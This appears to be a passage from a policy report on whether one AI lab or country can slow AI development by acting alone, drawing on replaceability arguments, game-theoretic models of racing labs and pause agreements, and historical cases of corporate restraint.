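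An experiment could avoid this problem. Researchers could give the people who approve releases invented case files that describe the same model and commercial prospects but randomly vary the evidence about safeguards. Their answers would show how much extra capability they would accept if safeguards were better. People may be more cautious in an exercise than when a competitor is about to launch, so half the files could also mention a rival's release date.

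## Whether one company or country can slow AI by acting alone

A researcher who thinks AI labs are taking too much risk can refuse to work for them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the labs were "gambling with our lives". The usual reply is that the lab will hire someone else. Companies and governments make the same argument about their rivals to explain why they can't slow down alone.

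### Refusing a job

The replaceability argument is that a person's real effect in a job is the difference between what happens when they take it and what would have happened if they had turned it down. If someone equally good would have taken the job instead, that difference is close to zero, whether the work is good or harmful. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, helped popularise the idea.

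In 2014 the charity published an economic analysis of how many jobs one extra worker adds to a field. According to 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, the extra worker pushes the wage down very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers leave. In the terms of the leakage formula, the number of jobs added is D/(S + D), where D is the slope of employers' demand and S is the slope of other workers' supply. A refusal removes the same number. The analysis gives rough answers for different fields:

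| Field | Jobs added by one more worker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical training, barristers | Close to 0 | The number of places is fixed |
| Banking, consultancy | Less than 0.5 | Workers can easily move to other industries |
| Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Workers strongly prefer this kind of work |
| Very specialised organisations | Close to 1 | The organisation can't find enough suitable people |

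AI labs could fall almost anywhere in this range. Suppose their demand for researchers has an elasticity of 1. If the supply of researchers has an elasticity of 0.2, one researcher's refusal to work for the labs leaves them with 0.83 fewer researchers. If people in other AI jobs can switch easily and the supply elasticity is 2, it leaves them with 0.33 fewer.

Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, objects that some firms hire everyone who is good enough, so a person who turns down a job there isn't replaced. He adds that hiring is so opaque that outsiders can rarely tell who else would have taken a job. Paul Christiano replied that firms probably raise their standard for "good enough" as more people enter the field, which restores some of the offset. He also saw no reason to assume, just because hiring is opaque, that nobody else would fill the job.

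80,000 Hours later agreed that it had sometimes oversimplified the argument, including when using it as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It apologised for this, and for being slow to correct it, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. It pointed out that a lab's first-choice candidate may be much better than its second, and that the second is free to do something else if the first takes the job. Even if a replacement would have done half as much harm, the person who takes the job is still responsible for much of the harm. Many moral theories also forbid people to do harm that someone else would otherwise have done.

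### When one lab slows down

A lab that slows its capability research also changes how much its rivals gain from moving fast. Gan studies this using the model of three racing labs described earlier. One lab commits to less capability research, and the other two choose their best responses. If no lab makes this commitment, each lab in this model puts 50% of its compute into capability research and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%.

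| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The 0.06% in the top row is the share that would be best for the three labs together. It almost amounts to a pause.

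The rivals slow down in every row, so the offset rate is negative. If they had stayed at 50% when the first lab nearly stopped, the risk would have been 61%. Their response reduces it to 57%, which makes the offset rate roughly −30%. One lab acting alone still achieves little, because it controls only a third of the danger. At full speed each lab has a 37% chance of causing a catastrophe, so two labs at full speed would leave a 60% risk even if the third were perfectly safe.

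When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down too or speed up. If one of the three labs drops back almost completely, each rival's chance of winning the commercial prize rises from 33% to about 49%. The rivals then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution, but they are also in a close race between two, where a small lead matters more. Which effect is stronger depends on how large the prize is compared with what a lab would be worth without it. If one of N equal labs slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times that value, and speed up if it is less. The threshold is 3 times for three labs and 15 times for five. Gan's main scenario is exactly at the threshold, so a slight slowdown has no effect on rivals, but the large slowdowns in the table do affect them.

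The restrained lab in this model keeps its chips and uses them to serve customers. A real lab might cancel its orders instead, and its rivals would get most of those chips because chip supply is rigid. But a lab that keeps its chips has to pay for them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A lab with commitments of that size needs customers who will stay even if its rivals have better models.

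Gan also finds that labs wouldn't keep a voluntary pledge to slow down together, because each would gain by speeding up again. If all labs immediately published every discovery about capabilities, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the best common pace without a rule. But real labs publish late, keep some research private and have foreign competitors who would read the publications.

### What happened when companies held back

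OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019. That August, before OpenAI released it, two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Another student, Connor Leahy, had also tried to copy the model but decided not to publish his attempt.

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. Google had a similar chatbot and was cautious about offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic and Google released theirs the following March. Their restraint may have delayed the race by some months, but it also let OpenAI become the best-known company in the field.

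In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and Palantir became the main one. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

In at least one case, competitors also restricted sales after one company withdrew from a market. In June 2020, during protests against police violence, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Within three days, Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. The protests put pressure on all three companies, so IBM's decision may not have caused the others. Specialist firms such as Clearview AI kept selling to the police.

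How fully the market offsets one company's refusal depends on what we count, as a dispute in 2026 shows. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The same day, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified military networks. If we count suppliers of AI to the military, the offset was close to 100% within hours. But OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Critics doubted that the contract's wording would prevent these uses, but if it does, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic without getting the uses that Anthropic had refused.

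Rivals stepped in most quickly when they already had a similar product or could build one cheaply. These are well-known cases, though, and when a lab quietly drops a dangerous project, there is no record of whether anyone else took it up.

Companies also copy steps that require little sacrifice. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, chief executive Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to the same step.

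### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it together with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Each company promised to set up:

- internal controls that monitor its models, for example for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons
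- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board to review the findings.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. The accord has no penalties and is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) adds that the signatories left open the possibility of turning the accord into law.

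*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on capability research. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change that. The audits could still reduce risk, though some of that reduction would be offset, as described earlier.

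The signatories can reply that they weren't trying to slow AI development. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Common standards also make it easier for each company to pay for audits, since its main American competitors have promised to do the same. A joint limit on speed would be legally riskier. Gan notes that even the meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

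Rosenbacke and colleagues make a more general case for small first steps. They examined fifty older ways of controlling powerful people and organisations, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. They want each lab to publish who can stop a release, and how long a system takes to build compared with how long it takes to check. A lab could do this alone without slowing down or revealing technical secrets. But their examples, such as football referees and the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, are rules that caught on, so they don't show how often a first step fails to catch on.

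### How growing compute undoes part of a pause

Even if no rival takes advantage of a pause, the lab itself can make up for lost time. It can keep installing chips while research is stopped, then use them to work faster when research resumes. Critics of pauses call this unused computing power an overhang.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the effect for a single lab. Compute quadruples every year, and research speed rises with its square root, so the same share of compute does research twice as fast after a year. If development would take 18 months without a pause, a lab that waits 12 months before starting needs only about 11 months and finishes in month 23 instead of month 30. The 12-month pause delays completion by only about 5 months, an offset rate of 56%. If the lab starts immediately and takes the 12-month pause at month 12, it finishes about 9 months late,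 because it has less work left to speed up.

After a year's pause, the lab can choose not to catch up. Its compute has grown by then, so it can repeat its original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and reach every later level of capability exactly a year late. A pause therefore delays AI by its full length only if labs limit their research afterwards or their compute doesn't grow during the pause.

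Catching up doesn't necessarily cancel the safety benefit. Even in Gan's extreme case, where researchers learn nothing about safety during the pause, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the chance of a catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points. The lab waits while its models are fairly harmless, and later spends less time with each dangerous one. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the risk, because the lab then waits with a model that is already dangerous.

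This result assumes that training a more capable model is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushing makes it much more dangerous, a pause followed by a sprint could backfire. The AI Futures Project has warned that international agreements carry this risk, because compute that countries leave unused could lead to very fast progress when an agreement ends.

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a pause helps much more when the lab moves its research compute to safety. A year's pause at the start, followed by development at the original pace, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. A similar pause that begins in month 1.5 and ends with a return to the full research share leaves a 20% risk. Waiting for better models to study helps only under particular conditions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless, the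 best time to pause is about month 9, but this leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

### When one country pauses

A country that pauses alone can lose its lead, but this may take longer than the size of the lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a follower that is six months behind and makes most of its progress by learning from the leader.

If the gap between them is 100 points, the follower's own research closes about 3.4 points a month, and learning from the leader closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower at first advances by nearly 17 points a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. But as the gap shrinks, the follower has less to learn from the leader and relies more on its own slower research, so catching up takes 12 months.

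| What the two countries do | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

In this scenario the leader gains almost as much by pausing alone for a year as from a joint pause of the same length, but it can't pause alone for longer without being overtaken. These figures depend on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes developing its AI, for example because it can then defend everyone against the other's AI. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until its own development is complete, a joint pause of 24 months still leaves a 79% risk.

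Some rules for domestic labs backfire when a rival is racing. Gan tests a limit on monthly risk that would reduce the risk from the leader's own labs from 75% to 65% but raise the global risk, which includes the follower, from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous, so the follower catches up at a high level of capability. A rule that keeps capability research at 5% of compute and safety at 25% throughout reduces the global risk to 41%.

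### Agreements that inspectors can check

A joint pause lasts only if neither country expects to gain by secretly continuing. Gan values the outcome for each country at 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race, which is worth 1 to each.

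Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of discovery is at least 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as they catch enough of them before the cheater pulls ahead.

The time available to catch a cheater shrinks during the pause, because compute keeps growing. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to overtake the paused leader. One that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs only 5.7, so inspections have to become more frequent. In Gan's example, the inspections needed to deter cheating cost each country 0.9 at the start and 1.8 after two years. By then they cost more than the 1.5 each country gains from pausing together, so neither would pay for them.

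| Version of the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main version | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, which inspectors check | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't start |

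Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. But the reason the agreement weakens applies more generally, and it suggests that countries should limit the growth of computing capacity as well as research. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited centres. This five-year pause is far longer than any version of the agreement in the table allows, so the plan would need much cheaper inspections or slower growth in compute.

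Greater danger can also make an agreement harder to enforce. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the country that discovers cheating may prefer to keep waiting, so its threat to restart isn't believable. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of joint safety research, and the agreement can hold only until month 10.

### What the two sides dispute

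Supporters of a pause can object that most of this pessimism is about acting alone, which few of them propose. Team Human, a campaign that Hiscott and Hendrycks describe, demands an international agreement to slow AI. The weakness of unilateral restraint is a reason to seek such an agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites.

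Opponents can reply that AI is a harder case than nuclear weapons, because a few months of secret research might change the balance between rivals, while a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two large arsenals. Gan's results support this point, because near-equal rivals have less time to respond to cheating. Amodei wants labs in democracies to slow down, but he also thinks the need to stay ahead of China limits how far they can.

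The two sides also weigh delay differently. In one version of Gan's single-lab model, the lab pauses development for several months to do safety research, and customers lose about 4% of the value of AI services over five years, but about half over the first two. That early loss will seem large to people who expect AI to cure diseases soon, but not to those who take a 75% risk of catastrophe seriously.

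A leading country can, on its own, increase how long it can pause before a follower catches up. In Gan's model, the follower catches up in 12 months if neither of two measures is taken. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, extends this to 13.3 months. Halving what the follower learns from the leader, through better security at the leader's labs, extends it to 14.9 months. If the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer, the first measure reduces global risk by about 5 percentage points and the second reduces it by 11.
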